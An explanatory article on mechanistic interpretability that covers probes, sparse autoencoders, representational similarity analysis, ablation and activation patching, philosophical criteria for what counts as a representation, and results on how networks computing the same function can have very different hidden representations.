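# Linking internal neural network representations to the computation they support

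## Representations, computations and the ways to test them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. Engineers choose the program's general form, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training and to explain the network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

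Researchers can often recover a fact about the input from a network's activations even though the network's output does not depend on that fact. Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could recover the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Showing that a system uses information, and how, takes more evidence than showing that the information is present, and methods differ in how much of that evidence they provide.

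What counts as explaining a computation also depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels: the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For a cash register, these are arithmetic, a procedure for adding digit by digit, and its gears or chips. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models.

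### The parts of a network

A neural network is made up of layers. For a given input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the output of earlier layers. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in a space with *n* dimensions, so researchers describe activations in terms of directions and distances. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. Researchers disagree about whether the network must also use the pattern for it to count as a representation.

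Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a list of numbers standing for the token itself. Every layer contains parts that "read" from this stream, meaning that they multiply the current vector by a matrix of weights, and then "write" to it, meaning that they add their result to the vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum:

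stream = token embedding + everything the attention heads have added + everything the MLPs have added

Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, then brings over a mixture of what it reads there in proportion to those weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works within a single position. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Heads and neurons both add to the stream, and *Weight Patching* (2026) treats each as a unit that contributes a term to the sum. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For example, Gaperon, the language model examined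 in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

Some newer transformers have several parallel residual streams. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with learned mixing between the streams, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes one with four streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability tools still assume a single stream.

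The additive design partly explains why unused information is so common. Whatever a part adds to the stream stays there unless a later part cancels it, so something layer 3 wrote may still be recoverable at layer 20 even if nothing after layer 5 reads it. Many neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

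### Reading activations

A feature is a property that the network tracks, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers usually identify a feature with a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the activations, rather than with a single neuron. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes single directions as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, since some representations are curved or spread over several dimensions.

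A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without knowing beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the one under study. Its first half converts an activation vector into a much longer list that is almost all zeros. Its second half rebuilds the original vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, one for each non-zero entry. With a dictionary eight times the width of the stream, Gaperon's 4,096 numbers would become a list of 32,768. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many entries active at once. The researchers then collect the inputs that activate an entry most and label the entry, for instance as "French text". The label describes when the entry is active but not what the network does as a result, if anything. Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may play no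 causal part.

A probe tests whether a property chosen in advance can be predicted from a network's activations. The researcher records activations for a set of labelled inputs, trains a simple model to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on held-out inputs. The model is usually linear, meaning a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. If it predicts well, the property is decodable. Researchers keep probes simple because a flexible one may compute a property that the activations don't already represent explicitly. Many also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels to see how well it predicts when there is no property to find.

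Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without requiring an interpretation of any particular direction in activation space. The researcher measures how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs in a set and records the results in a table. A second table for the same inputs comes from another network, a brain region or people's similarity judgments. If the tables correlate, the two systems tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. RSA does not measure how the activations affect later computation.

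### Changing activations

To find out whether the output depends on something inside, researchers change that thing while the network is running and see what happens.

Ablation removes a component, a connection or a direction from a network's computation. The researcher overwrites its activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the output with that of a normal run. Peng and colleagues used ablation to check what can be learned from a similarity measure. They trained a model of 781 million parameters with four parallel streams, numbered 0 to 3, and compared the streams using centred kernel alignment, a relative of representational similarity analysis. They then zeroed two streams at a time, restored one of the two, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions went away. Streams 1 and 3 had looked fairly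 similar, but when both were zeroed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82 per cent of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 only 67 per cent. Streams 0 and 2 were closer to interchangeable, at 81 and 75 per cent.

Ablation is blunt, because an activation carries many pieces of information at once and all of them go. Activation patching swaps in an activation from another run instead, so that the researcher can choose which piece to change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

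1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one.
4. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for other places in the network.

The parts of the network where swapping activations changes the answer process the landmark or recall its city. Swapping parts that only encode that the text is in English, or that it is about a location, does not change the answer, because both prompts share those features. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt into the English one would instead identify the parts that handle language.

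Steering shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE, or a difference between averages. To study refusal, for example, a researcher can take the mean activation over requests the model refuses and subtract the mean over requests it answers. The researcher then adds or subtracts a multiple of this difference in the residual stream as the model runs, and checks whether refusals become more or less frequent.

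A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found a well-known one in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, the model predicts C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also contains the information that B came before it. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, attends to the position that follows the earlier B and raises the logit of the token there, C. An account like this describes each component's causal role, meaning the particular operation it performs, as well as showing that the component matters.

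### A worked example

Take a network small enough to check by hand. It receives a coloured shape, and its only hidden layer holds two numbers, *h* = (shape, colour). Shape is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The output is

*y* = 3·shape + 0·colour

and a positive *y* means "square". Squares of either colour give 3 and circles give −3, so the network classifies all four possible inputs correctly.

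A probe for colour with the weights *w* = (0, 1) simply returns the second number and is right every time. To erase colour, subtract from *h* the part of it that lies along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

For a red square, *h* is (1, 1), both products equal 1, and *h*′ is (1, 0). The probe now returns 0 for every colour, so the colour information is gone, but *y* is still 3. The probe could decode colour perfectly from *h*, even though colour had no effect on *y*.

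Adding a second output, *z* = 2·colour, leaves the hidden layer and the probe's score unchanged, but erasing colour from a red square now takes *z* from 2 to 0. The same activation now has a role because of weights that come after it, so no measurement confined to *h* could tell the two networks apart. Barez and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a feature to be causally relevant, and under it colour becomes a feature only when *z* is added.

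The table applies each kind of intervention to a red square. The patched values come from a run on a blue circle.

| Change | *h* | *y* | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Erase colour | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Erase shape | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Patch in colour | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |
| Patch in shape | (−1, 1) | −3 | 2 |
| Steer by twice the colour direction | (1, 3) | 3 | 6 |

Erasing works cleanly here because 0 happens to be the average colour. If blue were 0 and red were 1, writing in a zero would turn the red square blue instead of removing its colour. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average a slightly better replacement than zero because zero has no special meaning in a network. The last row has a different weakness. No real input has a colour of 3, so results from such values need careful interpretation.

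Three questions that are easy to run together come apart in this example:

- Does the network solve the task? Its outputs on test inputs settle this.
- Does it represent a given quantity? A probe can show that the quantity is decodable.
- Does it use that quantity to get the answer? If so, changing the quantity changes the output in the way one would predict.

Suppose a researcher tests two networks using only red squares and blue circles. The networks have the same hidden layer, but one computes *y* = 3·shape from it and the other computes *y* = 3·colour. Both classify every test input correctly, and a probe reads shape perfectly from both. Erasing shape reveals that only the first network uses it, because that network's output drops to 0 while the other's stays the same. Testing a blue square would also distinguish them, since the colour-based network would classify it as a circle. Behaviour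 alone can therefore sometimes show which feature a network uses, if the test inputs vary in the right respect. The narrow sample can also mislead the researcher about what a probe detects. A probe trained on it to detect colour could learn the weights (1, 0), which read shape, and still score 100 per cent. Erasing that direction would reduce the shape-based network's output to 0, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network relies on colour.

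Knowing whether a network uses a representation may not tell us what operation it performs on it, which is why Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role. A network that computed *y* = 3·shape³ would match the original on every row of the table, because −1, 0 and 1 are their own cubes. Setting shape to 2 would distinguish them, because the original would output 6 and the cubic network 24. No real input sets shape to 2, so the two networks would always behave identically on this task.

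## Whether a state must be used to count as a representation

One of the two hidden numbers in the small network above tracked colour perfectly, but without the second output, *z*, nothing in the network used it. Whether that number represented colour depends on what "representation" means, and neuroscientists, philosophers and machine learning researchers use the word in different ways.

### The thin view and the use view

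The thin view holds that a state represents whatever someone can decode from it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a very permissive form in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate would represent how excited they are. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), notes that machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) links the thin view to a long philosophical tradition that starts from cases such as smoke carrying information about fire. If representing something just means carrying information about it, a successful probe is direct evidence of what a language model represents.

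The use view also requires the state to guide what the system does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that a pattern of brain activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. *Representation with a capital 'R'* uses "representation" for mere encoding and "Representation" for functional use.

Baker and colleagues note that processing can at best preserve the information in its input, so the pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any later layer of an image classifier does. The thin view, on which carrying information is enough for representation, therefore has the awkward consequence that the pixels represent the cat at least as well as any layer computed from them.

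An intermediate view avoids this by requiring that the information be usable, which in practice often means that a linear probe can recover it. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but extracting it takes much more processing. Later stages of the visual system make it linearly decodable, and on the intermediate view this reformatting creates the representation. But a system may not use all the information that is usable. In an informal poll that Baker and colleagues held at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers said they thought about representations in terms of downstream effects but published claims only about usability, and nobody reported the reverse.

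### Three criteria

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a version of the use view with three criteria, which they paraphrase from Harding. A pattern of activations *h* represents a property *Z* of the input if it meets all three:

- Information: *h* carries enough information about *Z* for a probe to predict *Z* from it.
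- Use: the model relies on that information for its task, so removing it makes the model perform worse.
- Misrepresentation: *h* can be wrong about *Z*. Patching in activations that carry the property should make the model more likely to treat an input that lacks it as having it.

Harding shows how a probe's score bears on the information criterion. The entropy *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the difference:

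*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), so the activations carry at least *H*(*Z*) minus that loss in information about *Z*. If *Z* is one of two equally common colours, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about colour. A high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, because a better probe might find it.

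Harding's use criterion requires an intervention to make the output worse in the way one would expect. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a language model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Erasing the information that the subject is singular should move both probabilities towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its performance might well suffer, but it would still get the verb's number right, so the intervention would have damaged something else. Causal abstraction offers a formal account of such expectations.

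Ayonrinde and Jaburi test for misrepresentation by inducing an error, whereas Harding does so by correcting one. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes an activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while changing other properties as little as possible. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, this supports the suspicion. Both tests require more than showing that an intervention harms performance, because the model has to behave as if the input had the specific property that the researcher wrote in.

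In the small network whose only output is *y*, colour meets the information criterion but fails the other two. When the network also computes *z*, colour meets all three, because patching in blue when the input is a red square makes the network compute the *z* of a blue square.

### Where the criteria come from

The link to success and failure comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In Harding's summary of the theory, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Without a task there would be no errors to explain. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain region that responds the same way to faces and electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by correlation alone, the region accurately represents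 the category "face or outlet". Its response to outlets is an error only if its task is something like identifying other people.

The philosopher Rosa Cao draws attention to who or what uses the information. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes patterns of activity that vary with something a scientist is interested in from anything that plays a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Harding also draws on Cao's *Putting representations to use* (2022) for the observation that tasks are easier to specify for machine learning models than for organisms, since training optimises an explicit objective. Harding adds that this is less straightforward for language models, which go through several stages of training with different objectives, and which people then use for tasks that none of those stages targeted.

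Harding's own contribution is to turn the criteria into tests that researchers can run on a language model. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, though researchers can treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to two parts of this scheme. It drops the misrepresentation criterion because, it argues, neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also argues that tying the criteria to a task makes claims about representation less general. For example, showing by Harding's criteria that a model represents whether a noun is plural when it chooses a verb would not show whether the same activations represent this when the model translates the sentence.

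### The experimenter's decoder and the system's own

A probe's weights come from fitting labels that the experimenter chose, while the next layer's weights come from training on the network's objective, so the two may pick out different information. In the small network, the colour probe had weights (0, 1) and the output *y* had weights (3, 0).

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) made this kind of argument about brain imaging. Neuroscientists train classifiers to predict what a person is looking at from activity in a brain region. Many take success as strong evidence that the region represents the difference between the stimuli. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum", and argue that it is false because researchers rarely know what information the classifier uses.

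Their main example is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where scientists understand fairly well how neurons encode the orientation of a line. A typical brain scan is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that do this, yet classifiers can decode orientation from it. The decoding may depend on small biases in how the scan samples the columns, larger biases in the region's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. So even where a region represents the property a classifier decodes, the classifier may rely on different information than the brain does. Comparing accuracy across regions can also mislead. Classifiers decode the direction of motion more reliably from V1 than from region MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion.

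Some of this doesn't apply to artificial networks, since a researcher can record every activation exactly. But a probe may still decode those activations differently from the network's later layers. Harding treats probes as proxies for how later layers might decode a property. No single probe is likely to match those layers, which handle many properties at once and never produce an explicit guess about any one of them. In Harding's ideal test of use, researchers therefore reduce the information available to every plausible probe. They have to decide which probes are plausible, for instance by allowing only small linear ones.

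*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for decoding, and that restriction makes sense for only one of them. To measure how much information is present, researchers should use a flexible decoder and guard against overfitting. To model how the brain reads the information, they should keep the decoder simple enough for a single downstream neuron or layer to imitate. A high score from a very flexible decoder is good evidence that the information is there, but weak evidence that anything in the system could read it.

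### Four kinds of evidence in neuroscience

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for a neural representation along four dimensions. In their example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, *s*, is ripeness; *n* is any other feature, such as colour; *r* is a neural response; and *b* is the person's decision.

| Dimension | Question | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
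| Sensitivity | How well can one infer *s* from *r*? | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*) |
| Specificity | How much of the variation in *r* does *s* explain? | *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*) |
| Invariance | With *s* fixed, is *r* unaffected by *n*? | 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* given *s*) / *H*(*r* given *s*) |
| Functionality | Do later processes use what *r* carries about *s*? | Effect of intervening on *r*, for example on *b* |

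The first three depend on which features the researcher considers. If ripe apples in an experiment tend to be red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness until someone includes ripe green apples. Functionality needs different evidence, because activity from *r* might spill over into a neighbouring area that is not involved in the decision, and that area would still correlate with both ripeness and the decision. Pohl and colleagues therefore hold that "use implies causality", and they give special weight to experiments that intervene directly on the neural response. In one, stimulating neurons that respond most to a particular direction of motion made animals more likely to report motion in that direction.

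In the small network with only the output *y*, the second hidden number isn't functional, yet it scores perfectly on sensitivity and specificity to colour. If the four inputs are equally common, colour has an entropy of 1 bit, and the number carries that bit and nothing else, so both measures equal 1.

### From use to mechanism

Hu and colleagues separate the inferences that lead from an observation to a mechanism:

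1. A state represents some information, in the sense that a researcher can decode it.
2. The network's computation uses that information.
3. A component has a particular causal role.
4. The components and their roles depend on one another in a particular way, which is the mechanism's organisation.

They add that the choice to study a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit is itself a hypothesis, and that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. They also recommend checking what stays the same across conditions. Some circuit-level algorithms remain fairly consistent over training even when the components that carry them out change, so a description of the algorithm may remain accurate after a list of its components is out of date. Researchers needn't follow a fixed order and can return to earlier questions as evidence comes in.

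Work on songbirds illustrates the gap between use and causal role. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The immediate disruption therefore doesn't show that the region performs an operation that singing requires. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the region itself does. It shows that the region matters to a normally singing bird, which is compatible with several accounts of its function. To choose between them, a researcher has to specify the region's operation and predict which downstream quantities an intervention should change, when, and which it should leave unchanged.

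Finding out how the parts of a system are organised takes further experiments, often ones that combine interventions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in the left and right halves of part of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each half might sustain this activity independently, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. These results suggest that the halves are partly redundant and that either can restore the other's activity.

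### Reasons not to insist on use

Pragmatists let the meaning of "representation" depend on what a researcher is trying to explain. Baker and colleagues take this position and deny that the use view is more correct than the others. Downstream effects may not matter to someone studying how training changes the format of information, but they do matter to someone explaining a particular mistake. The philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed researchers and concluded that the field's use of the word is confused and unclear. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 213 Representations in Minds and Brains*, a podcast episode with both of them, they later argued that this variety may be acceptable and may even help disciplines communicate. Even for a pragmatist, whether a network's output depends on some piece of information is a factual question, and the answer is the same whatever researchers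 call the state that carries it.

Whether a state is used also depends on which system counts as the user. Baker and colleagues point out that neurons may hold something in working memory that the animal never needs to act on. The memory system uses the information even though behaviour doesn't reveal it. Similarly, an experiment that measures only a network's final output could miss uses inside the network.

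Others value unused information for what it makes possible later. Engineers often fine-tune a network trained on one task by training it further on another. As Baker and colleagues note, this requires the original network to contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not it ever used it. They cite an image classifier trained only to name categories of object, whose intermediate layers also carried linearly decodable information about each object's pose. A new task could draw on that information, much as adding *z* to the small network gave colour a use without altering the hidden layer. Similarly, someone may memorise a phrase in a foreign language by its sound alone and respond to its meaning only after learning the language. On a strict use view, the stored phrase would not count as a representation while it matters for learning but not yet for behaviour.

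A more radical alternative is to describe computation without mentioning representation. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argued in "Computation without Representation" (2008) that a process counts as a computation because of how it manipulates its states according to rules, regardless of what, if anything, those states represent. On this account, "multiply the first hidden number by 3" fully describes how the small network computes *y*, without referring to squares or circles. Baker and colleagues note that some abilities, such as planning for an absent or imaginary situation, seem hard to explain without internal states that stand for something. That is a reason to keep representation in some explanations, but it doesn't show that every computation needs it. A researcher who accepts Piccinini's account can still run every intervention on the small network and learn which hidden number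 each output depends on. Calling those numbers "shape" and "colour" would be a further claim about how they relate to the inputs.

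## Mathematical results: one function, many representations

In the small network with outputs *y* and *z*, adding an output weight gave colour a use without altering the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that representation and function can also come apart the other way, and worked out exactly how far in one class of networks. These have two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them:

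*h* = *W*₁*x*

output = *W*₂*h* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *h* is the hidden layer, and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights. The output depends on the weights only through the product *W*₂*W*₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product.

### Changing one and keeping the other

Choose any invertible matrix *Q*, meaning a matrix whose effect some other matrix, *Q*⁻¹, undoes. Replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The hidden layer changes from *h* to *Qh*, but the output is

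*W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

which is the same as before for every possible input.

In the small network with both its outputs, *y* = 3·shape and *z* = 2·colour, setting *Q* to diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The output weights change to compensate. The similarity of two inputs in the table is the sum of the products of their matching hidden numbers.

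| | Original network | After applying *Q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layer for a red square | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Weight from the first hidden number to *y* | 3 | 0.3 |
| Weight from the second hidden number to *z* | 2 | 20 |
| Outputs for a red square | *y* = 3, *z* = 2 | *y* = 3, *z* = 2 |
| Similarity of red square and blue square | 0 | 99.99 |
| Similarity of red square and red circle | 0 | −99.99 |

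In the original network, a red square is as similar to a blue square as it is to a red circle. After the change, the hidden layer seems to sort inputs by shape and almost ignore colour, although *z* depends on colour exactly as much as before. With diag(0.1, 10), it would seem to sort them by colour instead. RSA could therefore rate these networks as very different even though they compute the same function.

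If each column of a matrix *H* contains the hidden-layer activations for one input, the full table of similarities that RSA uses is *H*ᵀ*H*. Applying *Q* to the hidden layer changes the table to *H*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*QH*. If *Q* is a rotation or reflection, *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, so the table stays the same. In this example, *Q*ᵀ*Q* is diag(100, 0.01), so shape now has 10,000 times as much weight as colour in the similarities.

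A linear probe retrained on the new hidden layer would still decode colour perfectly, since it only has to multiply the second number by 10. But a probe trained on the old layer may fail. If *Q* swaps the two hidden numbers, for example, the old colour probe returns shape. Braun and colleagues simulated something similar by moving a network's weights at random among solutions that compute the same function, and a decoder fitted at the start soon made large errors. Neuroscientists have observed "representational drift" in several species, in which neural responses to a stimulus change over time while behaviour stays stable. Such drift doesn't necessarily mean the function has changed.

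The two earlier networks that computed *y* = 3·shape and *y* = 3·colour illustrate the opposite case, since they share *W*₁ and differ only in *W*₂. Their *H*ᵀ*H* is identical, so RSA would find a perfect match between two different functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but "functional" there refers to what can be decoded for a task. The two networks are alike in that sense, because each feature can be decoded equally well from either network.

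### Four families of solutions

Training data constrain a network only on the kinds of input they contain. Braun and colleagues therefore classify the directions in which inputs can vary as relevant, irrelevant or unobserved. In the network whose only output is *y*, shape is relevant and colour is irrelevant. An additional input for size would be unobserved if it were 0 in every training example.

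They then define four families of solutions. All of them fit the training data as well as a linear network can, and three also minimise some further quantity. In the table, *X* is the matrix of training inputs, so *W*₁*X* is *H*, and ‖*A*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix *A*.

| Family | Also minimises | Similarity matrix *H*ᵀ*H* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost any |
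| Least-squares solutions | ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖² | almost any |
| Minimum-representation-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum-weight-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

In a least-squares solution, size must have no effect on the output, because any effect would make *W*₂*W*₁ larger without improving the fit. But this constrains only the product, in which *Q* cancels, so it barely restricts the hidden layer. The network can even carry irrelevant information into the part of the hidden layer that the output weights act on, as long as other weights cancel its effect.

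The two minimum-norm families penalise each layer separately. For the small network with both outputs, ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² is 2 + 13 = 15. Applying diag(10, 0.1) raises it to about 500. The lowest possible value is 10, which the network reaches when each layer multiplies shape by √3 and colour by √2. Rotating or reflecting the hidden layer doesn't change the total, so individual hidden units can differ considerably between solutions while *H*ᵀ*H* stays the same.

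Hidden layers in these families also contain no unused information. If the small network computes only *y*, the weight that brings colour into the hidden layer adds to the total without improving the fit, so it is zero at the minimum. More generally, on the training inputs, everything in the hidden layer of a minimum-norm solution can be recovered from the network's output. Therefore, if a probe decodes an unused property from a linear network and the output doesn't reveal that property, the network is outside these two families.

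To show how much freedom the other two families leave, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. The network receives a random code for an item, such as a pea, and must report 31 facts about its place in the hierarchy, for instance that it is alive, a plant and not an animal. They found a least-squares solution in which the hidden activations for the 16 items, laid out as a grid, form a picture of an elephant. This network performs the task as well as any other solution. Its similarity matrix is highly structured, but none of that structure comes from the hierarchy. In the minimum-representation-norm solution, items closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden activations. In the minimum-weight-norm solution, the hidden activations reflect both the hierarchy and similarities among the input codes.

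This affects how much researchers can learn by comparing two networks. In simulations on a small random task, RSA scores involving least-squares solutions varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, but the two kinds of minimum-norm solution didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function. Braun and colleagues also tested linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression can predict one network's activations from another's. Networks with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but scores depended more on which family of solutions the networks belonged to.

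### Why noise in the weights matters

Hidden layers often reflect the structure of a task, in brains as well as in artificial networks. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that might explain this, but two plausible candidates did not explain it.

Requiring good generalisation does not determine the hidden layer. The output for a new input is still *W*₂*W*₁*x*, so every choice of *Q* gives the same test error, and the solutions that do best on a second dataset include ones with almost any hidden layer. Requiring robustness to noisy inputs does not determine the hidden layer either. If random noise *ξ* with variance *σ*² is added to each input, the output shifts by *W*₂*W*₁*ξ*, and the expected error grows in proportion to *σ*²‖*W*₂*W*₁‖². Least-squares solutions minimise this quantity, and the elephant network is one of them.

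Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. Add random matrices *N*₁ and *N*₂ to the weights and multiply out:

(*W*₂ + *N*₂)(*W*₁ + *N*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x* + *W*₂*N*₁*x* + *N*₂*W*₁*x* + *N*₂*N*₁*x*

The noise is independent and averages zero, so in the expected squared error the cross terms vanish and each noise term contributes its own average square:

- *W*₂*N*₁*x* is noise from the first layer after the second has amplified it. Its contribution grows with ‖*W*₂‖².
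- *N*₂*W*₁*x* is noise in the second layer multiplied by the hidden activations. Its contribution grows with ‖*W*₁*X*‖².
- *N*₂*N*₁*x* contributes the same amount however the layers divide the work.

If the noise levels in the two layers are scaled suitably, noise in the weights increases the loss by an amount proportional to ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖², plus a constant. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so they alone are the most robust to noise in the weights, and the task determines their similarity matrix.

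In the small network, for example, the path from shape to *y* has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, whose product is 3. Noise of variance *σ*² in each weight adds *σ*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the expected squared error, plus a term that is the same however the product is split between them. The first term is 10*σ*² for the original weights, 1 and 3, about 100*σ*² for 10 and 0.3, and 6*σ*² when both weights are √3.

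Weight noise also penalises unused information. The weight from colour to *y* should be 0, but noise moves it away from 0, so if the hidden layer carries colour, some of it leaks into *y*.

Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may have similar representations partly because of pressure towards this kind of robustness, including from training penalties that favour small weights. They regard this as a bias that some systems have, so a researcher who relies on it needs evidence that the system under study has it.

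### Networks with nonlinear steps

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A general *Q* no longer works, because the ReLU comes between *Q* and *Q*⁻¹ and stops them from cancelling. But diag(10, 0.1) still works, because multiplying a number by 10 or 0.1 before a ReLU has the same effect as doing so afterwards.

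Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. In separate tests, they made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling units or adding units with no effect on the output. As in the linear case, these changes made the networks more sensitive to noise added to the weights, but did not affect accuracy without noise.

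Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a much fuller account for networks with one hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. They prove that a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden layer through only three operations and their reverses:

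- **Addition.** Add units whose effects on the output cancel. The simplest case is a single unit with an output weight of 0.
- **Duplication.** Replace a unit with several copies that share its output weight between them.
- **Scaling.** Multiply a unit's incoming weights by some factor and divide its output weights by the same factor. ReLU allows any positive factor, while some other nonlinear functions allow only a change of sign.

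Each hidden unit contributes a term to *H*ᵀ*H*, so the similarity matrix splits into two parts. The essential part comes from features needed to compute the function, and every network related by these symmetries must contain some version of them. The auxiliary part comes from features that have no net effect on the output. Scaling and duplication can make either part arbitrarily large or small relative to the other.

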